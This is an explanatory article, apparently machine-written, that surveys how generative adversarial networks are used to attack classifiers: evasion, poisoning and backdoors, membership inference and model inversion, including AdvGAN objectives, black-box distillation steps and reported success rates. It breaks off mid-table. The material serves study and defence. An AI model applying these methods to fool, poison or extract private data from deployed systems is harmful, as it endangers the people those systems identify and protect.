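# Attacks on machine-learning systems that use generative adversarial networks: a catalogue by threat model, attack type, GAN variant and training setting

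## What is a generative adversarial network, and why is it useful to an attacker?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other to produce synthetic data resembling a given collection, such as new faces from a set of faces. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether a sample is real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, and image quality improved greatly over the next four to five years. Diffusion models have since improved it further, according to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), a technical history of the field.

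Since 2017, researchers have also used GANs to attack other machine-learning systems. In some attacks, the attacker tries to cause errors, either by making a trained model give wrong outputs (evasion) or by corrupting its training (poisoning). In others, the attacker tries to learn private information, such as whether a record was in the training set (membership inference), what a hidden class of data looks like (class representation inference), or which input produced an observed output (preimage inference).

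### The model under attack

The model under attack, called the target model, is usually a classifier. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each of several classes. A loss function measures how wrong the answer is, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

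The gradient of the loss describes how the loss changes when each number it depends on rises slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the input to learn which pixels to change to increase the loss. This requires white-box access, in which the attacker sees the parameters or gradients. Under black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which are confidence scores or, in the label-only case, just the predicted class.

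### Two networks, one objective

The generator G takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, and returns a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. As the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains, the discriminator learns by ordinary supervised learning with two classes, real and fake. It is a classifier like any other, except that half its training data keep changing as the generator improves. Both networks share one objective:

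$$V(D,G) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]}_{\text{score on real samples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]}_{\text{score on generated samples}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the real data and $p_z$ for the distribution of the latent vectors. The first term is high when real samples get scores near 1, and the second is high when generated samples get scores near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it, which is written as $\min_G \max_D V$. Goodfellow and colleagues compared D to police and G to counterfeiters, with each side improving because the other does.

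In practice, D and G are trained in turns. The training program draws a batch of latent vectors and a batch of real examples and moves D one step up the gradient of V, then draws fresh latent vectors and moves G one step down. Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that D classifies them as fake with near certainty, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ becomes almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore advised training G to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient at the start.

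The generator receives no training examples, only the gradient that flows back through the discriminator. Shirvani lists this property among the advantages of the design. It also makes the design easy to adapt to other purposes, because any differentiable model, including one that someone wants to attack, can replace the discriminator or be used alongside it.

### What a trained discriminator reveals

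Suppose the generator stands still for a moment while the discriminator trains to perfection. At each point x the objective contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$. An expression of the form $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ is largest at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)}$$

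A toy case makes this concrete. Let there be only three kinds of image, which the real data and the generator produce at different rates:

| Kind of image | Share of real data | Share of generated data | Best discriminator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Among 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, 800 are of kind A, and 600 of those are real. The best score for kind A is the fraction that are real, 600/800 = 0.75. That score contributes −0.45 to the objective, compared with −0.52 for a score of 0.9 and −0.55 for a score of 0.5.

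Rearranging the formula gives $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{generated}}$. For kind A the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3, and the generator's share is 0.2, so the share in the real data is 0.6. Someone who holds the discriminator and can draw samples from the generator can therefore estimate the density of the real data, that is, how common each kind of record is, even if they have never seen that data.

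Two things limit this. First, the score is relative to the generator, so once the generator matches the data exactly, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and its scores carry no information. (In the toy case V is −1.14; a perfect generator would lower it to −log 4, about −1.39.) Second, a real discriminator only approximates the ideal one, because it learns from a finite sample. This second limit can help an attacker, because a discriminator with few training data tends to overfit and can then score its training records higher than similar records it was not trained on, which is the kind of gap that membership inference uses.

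### The variants that attacks use

The 2014 design was hard to train. If the generator gets too many updates relative to the discriminator, it may map many different latent vectors to the same output, a failure known as mode collapse. Much of the later work dealt with that problem or gave the user more control over the output.

DCGAN, the deep convolutional GAN, builds both networks from convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced it in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, along with design rules that kept training stable in most settings. Their bedroom generator turned a latent vector of 100 numbers into a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. When they moved step by step from one latent vector to another, every image along the way still looked like a plausible bedroom.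 The discriminator's internal features also transferred to a new task. A classifier that used them reached 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which the discriminator had never trained.

CGAN, the conditional GAN, adds labels. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed extra information y, such as a class label, to both networks:

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real }(x,\,y)}[\log D(x, y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random }z,\;\text{label }y}[\log(1 - D(G(z, y),\, y))]$$

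As before, D trains to raise V and G to lower it, but D now judges each sample together with its label.

The user can now choose which digit the model generates, such as a 7. Mirza and Osindero presented their modest early results as a proof of concept. On handwritten digits, their model scored below the unconditional GAN on an estimate of likelihood.

AC-GAN, the auxiliary classifier GAN, also gives the generator a class label, but the discriminator has to predict the class instead of receiving it as input. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, split the objective into $L_S$, the log-likelihood of the correct source (real or fake), and $L_C$, the log-likelihood of the correct class. The discriminator is trained to maximise $L_S + L_C$ and the generator to maximise $L_C - L_S$, so both objectives increase when the class is easier to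 recognise. They trained 100 separate models, each on ten of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A standard image classifier assigned the intended label to only 10.1% of the generated 128 × 128 images, compared with 81% of real training images at that resolution.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) is designed to find such controls without labels. It splits the generator's input into noise z and a short latent code c, and adds a term that rewards high mutual information between c and the output, so that the code can be inferred from the sample. A small extra network Q guesses c from the sample, and its success gives a lower bound $L_I$ on the mutual information. The objective becomes $\min_{G,Q}\max_D V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q)$. On handwritten digits, a ten-way code learned to represent the type of digit, and inferring this code from an image classified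 the digit with 5% error. Two continuous codes learned to control rotation and width. An attacker can therefore adjust a few meaningful inputs instead of a hundred that have no clear meaning.

WGAN, the Wasserstein GAN, changes the yardstick. With an optimal discriminator, the original objective measures the gap between real and generated data by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, showed with a small example why that can fail. Take two parallel vertical lines a distance θ apart, one holding the real data and one the generated data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ other than zero, however close the lines are, so the gradient gives no hint of which way to move. The Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of carting the probability mass of one distribution over to the other, equals |θ| and shrinks steadily as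 the lines approach. In generator and discriminator notation the objective is

$$\min_G \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. D is now called a critic, because its score is no longer a probability. The formula for $D^*$ above does not hold for a critic, which matters to any attack that reads densities from the score.

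Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by clamping every weight of the critic to a narrow range, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced the clamp with a penalty, $\lambda(\lVert\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\rVert_2 - 1)^2$, that keeps the length of the critic's gradient near 1 at points between real and generated samples. They trained 200 randomly drawn architectures with both this version (WGAN-GP) and the standard GAN objective. At a middling threshold of image quality, WGAN-GP succeeded on 189 and the standard GAN on 42. That difference matters to an attacker who must train a GAN on whatever data are available.

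CycleGAN translates between two sets of images without needing matched pairs. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) uses it to turn horses into zebras, for example. The method trains one generator, G, to translate from set X to set Y, another, F, to translate from Y to X, and a discriminator for each set. With only the discriminators to satisfy, G could turn a photograph of a horse into any convincing zebra image, even one unrelated to the photograph. A cycle-consistency loss therefore penalises the pixel-by-pixel difference between an image x from X and F(G(x)), and between an image y from Y and G(F(y)), so that each translation has to keep enough of the original image to reconstruct it.

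*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras et al., 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which generates high-resolution faces. StyleGAN converts the latent vector into an intermediate vector before generating the image. Early layers then set pose and shape, and later layers set colour and fine detail. The paper also released 70,000 face photographs at 1024 × 1024 pixels, so anyone can train a generator of plausible faces without collecting pictures. Moving the intermediate vector closer to its average pulls every output toward a single "mean" face, which gives the user a simple way to trade variety for a lower risk of malformed faces.

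### Three uses in an attack

Attackers use a GAN to make crafted inputs quickly, to generate a substitute for data they lack, and to limit a search to realistic inputs. One attack may use a GAN in more than one of these ways.

A GAN's generator is fast because it produces each sample in a single forward pass, whereas diffusion models need several steps. To alter an image so that a classifier misreads it, an attacker can run a new optimisation for that image, which takes many gradient steps. Alternatively, the attacker can train a generator once, with the classifier's loss added to the GAN objective, and then alter each new image in one forward pass. Because the attacker must train the generator first, this is worthwhile only when they want many crafted inputs or want them quickly.

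An attacker seldom has the target's training set, so a GAN is useful as a source of substitute data. The attacker can train it on auxiliary data, which resemble the training data without being part of them, and then generate as many samples as needed. The attacker can label these samples by querying the target model and use them to train a surrogate model, an imitation of the target that the attacker can inspect. Mode collapse weakens this approach because the generator produces no samples from the part of the distribution it has dropped, and the attacker may not notice.

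Keeping a search realistic is the subtlest of the three. Suppose the attacker wants an input that a face recogniser assigns to a certain person with high confidence. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and nearly all their settings look like static, yet some of that static can still score highly. If the attacker holds a trained generator fixed and searches over latent vectors instead,

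$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L(f(G(z)))$$

where f is the target model and L measures the distance from the desired output, then a DCGAN leaves only 100 numbers to adjust, and the unbroken run of plausible bedrooms that Radford and colleagues observed suggests that most of what the search meets will look natural. The weakness is that the search can return only what the generator is able to draw. If the target's data lie outside that range, the answer will look convincing and be wrong.

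*Generative Adversarial Networks* (Cai, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), a survey of GANs in privacy and security, describes the attacker as the generator and the defender as the discriminator, with the roles swapped when the GAN is used for protection. This description fits attacks in which the generator trains directly against the system it must get past. It fits latent search poorly, because the GAN is fully trained before the attack begins and the defender takes no part in that training.

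### Neighbouring subjects

Using a GAN to carry out an attack is different from attacking a GAN. In an attack on a GAN, an outsider might try to learn whose hospital scans were used to train a generator, and may not use a GAN to do it. The two kinds of attack overlap when the outsider trains a GAN to imitate the victim's.

Deepfakes are synthetic pictures, video or speech that imitate real people, and they usually deceive humans. A forged video call can succeed without any model making an error. If an attacker submits the same forged face to a face-recognition system, or alters it to get past an automatic deepfake detector, the target is a model and the attack is evasion.

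### One round of federated learning

So far the target has been a finished model whose owner held all the training data and did the training alone, the centralised setting. In a decentralised setting several parties keep their own data and train jointly by exchanging parameters, gradients or internal features. Federated learning is the commonest form. A server coordinates many clients, which may be phones, hospitals or factories, and Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, who use a CGAN for a poisoning attack, describe a round in three stages:

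1. The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model further on its own private data and sends the updated version back.
3. The server combines the updates into a new global model, and the next round begins.

The usual way to combine the clients' values is to average them, weighted by the amount of data each client holds. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 records and return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for some parameter, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. Rounds repeat until the model stops improving or training reaches a preset limit.

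Raw data never leave the clients, which is the purpose of the arrangement, but the exchange lets an attacker act as a client or as the server, positions that an outsider to a centralised system would not have. Each chosen client repeatedly receives the full global model, and so has white-box access to it as it is trained on the other clients' data. A client can also send back any update it likes. The server sees each client's individual update unless some further protection hides it.

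### Differential privacy

The defence with the firmest mathematical footing is differential privacy, which limits how much the presence of one record, or of one person, can change what a procedure releases. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let A and A′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that differ in one unit. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

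$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(A') \in S] + \delta$$

A small ε means the result looks nearly the same with or without the unit, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When δ is zero, a result that has a 1% chance without the unit has at most a 1.11% chance with it if ε is 0.1, and at most a 2.72% chance if ε is 1. Training procedures usually achieve this guarantee by capping each unit's influence on an update and adding random noise.

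The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. At record level, neighbouring datasets differ in one record, such as a photograph, while at user level they differ in everything one person contributed. If someone has 200 photographs in the training set, a record-level guarantee of ε = 0.1 weakens to 200 × 0.1 = 20 for all of them together. The probability of an output can then change by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so the guarantee offers no meaningful protection. A user-level guarantee of 0.1 keeps that factor at 1.11 however many photographs there are, but it needs more noise to mask the larger change. In federated learning, the server can limit the size of each client's whole update and add noise, which gives a user-level guarantee when every client is one person's phone. When the client is a hospital, the same step protects the hospital's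 entire dataset, which is a stronger guarantee than any single patient needs and requires more noise.

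## How are GAN-based attacks classified?

Researchers have published GAN-based attacks, like other attacks on machine learning, under overlapping names. In *Generative Adversarial Networks: A Survey on Attack and Defense Perspective*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no earlier survey that classified GAN-based attacks systematically. They asked what threats GANs pose to the security and privacy of machine-learning systems, why GANs are useful for certain attacks, what strategies attackers can use, and what countermeasures can work.

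Their claim to be first applies only to classifying attacks that use GANs. Cai and colleagues had surveyed GANs in privacy and security two years earlier, focusing more on GANs as a solution. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) had covered both attacks that use generative models and attacks on such models.

Four things describe such an attack well enough to compare it with another:

- the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can do
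- the attack specification, meaning the family, whether the attacker is after one particular result, and whether the attack happens during training or afterwards
- the GAN variant
- the training setting, centralised or decentralised

Suppose three hospitals use federated learning to train a face-recognition model for their check-in desks, with one class for each patient, including patient 17.

### What the attacker knows and can do

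An attacker's knowledge and capability don't always go together. A hospital employee may be able to read the shared model but not alter it, while someone who secretly adds mislabelled photographs to a hospital's archive can do real damage without ever seeing the model.

Access to the model comes in levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. With label-only access, the attacker learns "patient 17" and nothing more.
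2. With confidence scores, the attacker also learns that the model gave patient 17 a probability of 0.90 and patient 4 a probability of 0.06.
3. Gray-box access, a loose term, adds some inside knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters.
4. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate the effect of every pixel on the answer.

Seeing scores rather than only labels helps an attacker a great deal. An attacker who slightly changes one pixel value and queries the model again can see whether the probability of patient 17 rose or fell, and use the change to estimate one entry of the gradient. Doing this for every number in a 64 × 64 colour image takes 12,288 extra queries for a single step of the search. If the attacker puts a DCGAN in front of the model and varies the latent vector instead, 100 extra queries are enough. Practical methods need fewer queries than this naive one.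 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With labels alone, a slight change usually does not alter the output, so the attacker has to find an input at which the label changes and search along that boundary.

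The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines "white-box" more strictly, to mean that the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. Taken literally, this would make membership inference unnecessary, since the attacker would already know which records were in the training data. For membership inference, however, the taxonomy requires only that a white-box attacker know the model's architecture and parameters, which is the more useful definition for privacy attacks.

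Auxiliary data are distinct from access to the model, and can matter just as much for a GAN. An attacker who sees only labels can still train a good face generator on 100,000 public photographs of faces, but an attacker with no face images may have nothing to train it on, even with access to every score. *Inference attacks based on GAN in federated learning* therefore treats black-box attacks with and without auxiliary information as two types.

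### Where the attacker stands

Each position an attacker can occupy comes with its own view of the system and its own means of changing it.

| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Answers to their own queries | Their own inputs |
| Supplier of training data | Often nothing | The records they supply |
| Client in federated learning | Each global model the server sends them | Their own updates |
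| Server in federated learning | Each client's update, unless some protection hides it | The global model that clients receive |

A passive attacker follows the rules of the system and only reads the data it can see. An active attacker breaks the rules, for example by sending a false update. Poisoning is always active, but an attack on privacy can be either. If the hospitals' server saves every update and analyses them later, the hospitals have no way to notice.

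An active attack can gain more information, but it has drawbacks. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* criticises an earlier GAN attack by a malicious client because it changes the shared model's architecture and disturbs its training, and because averaging dilutes the client's influence. For example, a hospital that holds a tenth of the training photographs moves the shared model by only a tenth of any error it reports. The server is in a stronger position because it handles every update and its own contribution is not diluted by averaging.

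### Five families

Researchers use the names of attacks inconsistently. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, found that some papers treat membership inference as a kind of model inversion, some use "model inversion" to mean guessing a person's hidden attribute, and some call model inversion "feature inference". It is therefore safer to define each family of attacks by what the attacker starts with and what counts as success.

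In the table, f is the target model, f(x) is the class it predicts for x, and T is its training set. h is the computation whose result the attacker observes, which can be the whole model, its first few layers, or a gradient calculation.

| Family | The attacker starts with | The attacker produces | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Some access to a trained model | An input x′ whose correct class is y | f(x′) ≠ y, or f(x′) = t for a chosen wrong class t |
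| Poisoning | Influence over training data or updates | Corrupted records or updates | The resulting model errs as the attacker intended |
| Membership inference | A record x and some access to the model | A yes or a no | The answer is yes exactly when x is in T |
| Class representation inference | A class c, with no data from it | New samples | The samples are typical of c |
| Preimage inference | An observation o = h(x*) of a hidden input x* | A candidate input x̂ | h(x̂) is close to o and, on a stricter test, x̂ is close to x* |

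**Evasion** attacks happen once the model is in use, in this case at the hospitals' check-in desks. A fraudster who wants to collect patient 17's prescription submits a photograph of their own face, altered slightly so that the model answers "patient 17". This is a targeted attack. If patient 4 only wants to go unrecognised, any wrong answer will do, and the attack is untargeted. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls these two types "error-specific" and "error-generic".

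Some GAN-based attacks do not fit the usual definition of evasion. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified sample, which fits a photograph with a little noise added. A GAN can also generate a face that belongs to no real person, which leaves no original to measure the change against or to supply the correct class. People usually determine the class by looking at the image.

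**Poisoning** attacks take place earlier, while the hospitals are still training the model. One hospital, or an intruder on its computers, trains that hospital's copy of the model on generated faces with false labels and sends the resulting update to the server. An untargeted attacker wants to make the shared model less accurate overall, while a targeted one wants it to identify a particular stranger as patient 17. A backdoor attack adds a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen pattern, such as a certain pair of glasses. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs.

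**Membership inference.** An insurer with a photograph of patient 17 might want to know whether it was in the training set. If the insurer could trace the photograph to a hospital that treats only one rare disease, confirming membership would reveal the diagnosis. The simplest method that Vassilev and colleagues describe counts a record as a member if the model's loss on it is lower than the average loss on training records. For example, if that average is 0.15 and the model gives the photograph's correct label a probability of 0.90, the loss is 0.11 and the photograph counts as a member.

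That verdict could easily be wrong, because a good recogniser should also be confident about new photographs of patient 17. High confidence may show only that the model can recognise the face. To show that the model was trained on this particular file, the attacker must find a difference between how it behaves on training photographs and on other photographs of the same people. (An insurer who only wants to know whether someone is a patient may not need membership inference at all, since the model is designed to recognise patients.) Researchers usually test the attack as a game in which a referee draws either a training record or a fresh one and the attacker has to say which. If the two are equally likely, guessing is right half the time.

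**Class representation inference.** Another of the three hospitals has never treated patient 17 but knows that class 17 exists. It trains a generator until the shared model classifies the generated faces as patient 17. The harm depends on what a class represents. Here each class is one person, so a typical sample is a likeness of that person. If the classes were "wears glasses" and "does not wear glasses", an equally successful attack would not expose anyone.

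In **preimage inference**, the attacker tries to recover a hidden input from values computed from it. Suppose software at a hospital desk computes internal features from a visitor's photograph and sends them to another machine. An eavesdropper who copies the features and has access to the layers that produced them can search for a face that gives the same values. The visitor need not have been a patient, and the photograph need not have been in any training set. In another version, the attacker is a server that receives a gradient from one hospital and tries to recover the batch of training photographs that produced it.

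Evasion and this visitor's case both happen when the model is in use, but attacks that use gradients or successive versions of the shared model happen during training. Privacy attacks therefore do not all happen at the same stage. The term "targeted" also applies to them only loosely, since it can mean that the attacker is after one person, one class or one record.

### A representative, a record and a preimage

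Vassilev and colleagues state that model inversion can generate images, such as faces, that are similar in meaning to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct the training data. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as an average representation of a class. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* likewise criticizes the earlier client attack for producing generic output.

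A toy model that adds two numbers shows how training records, class representatives and submitted inputs can differ. One class contains the training records (2, 3) and (4, 1). Their average, (3, 2), represents the class well but is not one of its records. If a visitor submits (1, 4), the attacker sees the output, 5. A search for a preimage might return (1, 4), which is neither a training record nor the class average, or it might return (0, 5), which nobody submitted. All of these inputs add up to 5, so the attacker cannot tell from the output alone which one was submitted.

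A GAN helps by ruling out inputs that look unnatural, but it cannot choose between two natural inputs that fit the observation equally well. More detailed observations leave fewer candidates. A feature vector with thousands of entries can contain far more information about a face than a single label does. This is one reason to judge a preimage attack by how closely its result matches the original input, and not only by how well it matches the observation.

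Model inversion is harder to classify. Many such attacks start with no observation of a real input, and the attacker searches for an input that the model would assign to patient 17 with a probability close to 1. The method is preimage inference with a desired output in place of an observed one, but the result is a class representative. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* defines the aim as reconstructing training data, but it models a distribution, whereas earlier work looked for a single data point to represent a class. These attacks can reasonably be grouped with preimage inference because they use the same methods, provided that readers do not take "inversion" as proof that a training photograph has been recovered.

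### The NIST taxonomy and the missing tool

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by aim. For predictive systems, such as classifiers, the aims are to compromise availability, by making the system unusable; integrity, by making it give answers that suit the attacker; or privacy. They also list six capabilities an attacker may have, including control of training data, control of the model and query access. For generative systems, they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions.

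In Vassilev and colleagues' classification, evasion fits under integrity, and membership inference has its own entry under privacy. Poisoning can fall under availability, as when a hospital sends junk updates to ruin the shared model, or under integrity, as when it teaches the model to confuse two patients. Class representation inference and preimage inference have no entries of their own. The closest entry is data reconstruction, where Vassilev and colleagues discuss model inversion.

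Another limitation is that the NIST taxonomy concentrates on privacy attacks against deployed models. A client that trains a GAN against the shared model from round to round, or a server that reconstructs training data from an update, attacks during training. Much of the GAN literature on federated learning therefore fits the taxonomy only partly or not at all.

The taxonomy does not classify attacks by the tool used. Altering a photograph with a GAN and altering it by following the classifier's gradient directly both count as evasion. GANs themselves appear mainly as a type of generative AI and as a possible target. This is sensible for a hospital that wants to know what could go wrong, since the patient is misidentified either way.

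A classification that leaves out the GAN hides what the attacker needs beforehand. A GAN moves much of the attacker's work to a training phase that the victim may never see, and the variant determines what data that phase requires. A CGAN needs labels, which the attacker may have to obtain by querying the target, and a CycleGAN needs two sets of images. The variant is less informative about the harm. Two attacks that differ only in their GAN can threaten the same patient in the same way, and a newer generator may replace the old one without changing the rest of the threat model.

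NIST released a draft successor to its 2025 edition on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) still arranges attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions, and has a new index for them. Comments are open until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

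### What the five families leave out

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients over 70. The NIST taxonomy lists it separately, and it belongs to none of the five families. However, an attacker who can generate typical members of a class could estimate that share by counting how many look old.

Model extraction also falls outside the five families. The attacker queries a model to copy its parameters, architecture or behaviour, and so is after the model rather than its training data. Rigaki and Garcia, who analysed more than 45 papers on privacy attacks, reflect this difference by classifying attacks partly by the asset targeted. Extraction matters to the five families mostly as preparation, because an attack developed with white-box access to a surrogate may also succeed against the original model.

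## How does a GAN make images that a trained classifier gets wrong?

An attacker who can compute a classifier's gradients does not need a GAN to fool it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell_f(x, y))$$

Here f is the target model, y the correct class and $\ell_f$ the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and, after each step, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Because ε is small, a person would normally give the altered image the same label as the original. *OTI* (2026), which proposes a measure of an image's vulnerability, describes attacks with full gradient access as nearly perfect.

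A GAN therefore needs another advantage, such as speed, less need for access to the classifier, or the ability to make images that a small change to an existing picture could never produce.

### AdvGAN

The best-known design is AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, applied to images. (They note that Hu and Tan had already used a GAN to disguise malware.) Its generator takes an image x in place of a random latent vector, and its output G(x) is a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to add to x. The altered image x + G(x) then goes both to a discriminator, which compares it with real images of the original class, and to the target model f. The full objective is

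$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x + G(x),\, t)}_{\text{fool the target}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(x + G(x)))]}_{\text{look real}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\max(0,\, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c)}_{\text{stay small}}$$

where t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The generator trains to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and the discriminator to raise it. The first term is low when f assigns the altered image to class t. The last is a hinge loss, which costs nothing until the perturbation's length exceeds a chosen bound c. With c = 2, a perturbation of length 1.5 adds nothing and one of length 2.3 adds 0.3. The weights α and β set how much realism and size count against success.

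Training optimises the generator's parameters once over the whole training set, so the attacker doesn't need to run a separate search for each image. In Xiao and colleagues' timings, making 1,000 altered images took more than three hours by optimisation, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, not counting the time to train the generator.

Xiao and colleagues call the attacker's access "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the target's gradients while training the generator but not afterwards. For example, a contractor who had the hospitals' face-recognition model for a week could train a generator in that time, return the model, and go on altering photographs for as long as the hospitals kept using the model. The name slightly understates the access, since the attack is fully white-box during that week.

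Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on three classifiers (A, B and C) for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on two for CIFAR-10. They let each pixel change by at most 0.3 on MNIST, where values run from 0 to 1, and by at most 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* gives these success rates against undefended models, in per cent:

| Access | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet |
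|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-white-box | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| Black-box, dynamic distillation | 93.4 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 78.5 | 81.8 |
| Black-box, static distillation | 30.7 | 66.6 | 87.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 |

The GAN term improves the attack's success rate as well as the images' appearance. Removing it lowered the success rate on MNIST from 98.3% to 91.1%, which is surprising because the term rewards realism rather than misclassification. Also replacing the hinge loss with a plain penalty on the perturbation's length lowered the rate to 86.2%. On 100 larger photographs, with each pixel changed by at most 0.01, AdvGAN fooled the Inception v3 classifier every time. Crowd workers who saw each original beside its altered copy chose the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about the same as guessing.

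### The black-box version

An attacker who sees only the target's outputs has no gradient to train the generator with. Xiao and colleagues solve this by distillation, training a surrogate model to give the same outputs as the target. In static distillation, the attacker queries the target with ordinary images that were not in the target's training set, trains the surrogate on the outputs, and then trains AdvGAN against the surrogate.

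The difficulty is that the surrogate has only learned to copy the target on ordinary images, and the generator's outputs are not ordinary. Dynamic distillation therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the surrogate fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Hold the generator fixed, query the target with the newly altered images as well as the originals, and train the surrogate on all the answers.

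Whenever the generator finds a weakness that only the surrogate has, the second step corrects that weakness. The effect is large, from 10.3% to 78.5% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Static distillation came close only on MNIST model C, which had the same architecture as the surrogate, a match an attacker would seldom have.

This attack still seems to depend on transferability, the tendency of an input made to fool one model to fool others too, although Xiao and colleagues say it does not. The generator's gradients all come from the surrogate, so an altered image still has to fool the target as well, which the repeated queries make much more likely. Their paper doesn't report how many queries the attack makes, which a defender would want to know.

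### Adversarial training

The main defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which the model's owner adds such images, with their correct labels, to the training set. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, this has nothing to do with the adversarial training of a GAN. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) solves

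$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y) \Big]$$

The inner step uses PGD to look for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel by more than ε, and the outer step adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The best MNIST model kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried, but the CIFAR-10 model kept only 46%.

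Adversarial training takes less computation when it uses one-step FGSM examples. It can then fail through gradient masking, in which the model stops giving useful gradients without becoming much harder to fool. Wiyatno and colleagues describe how attackers got around the masking. Ensemble adversarial training adds FGSM examples made against other models.

Xiao and colleagues tried AdvGAN against all three kinds. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of FGSM or the slow optimisation attack, whichever did better in each case. The MNIST entries are for models A, B and C, and the CIFAR-10 entries are for ResNet and Wide ResNet.

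| Defence | MNIST, AdvGAN | MNIST, better gradient attack | CIFAR-10, AdvGAN | CIFAR-10, better gradient attack |
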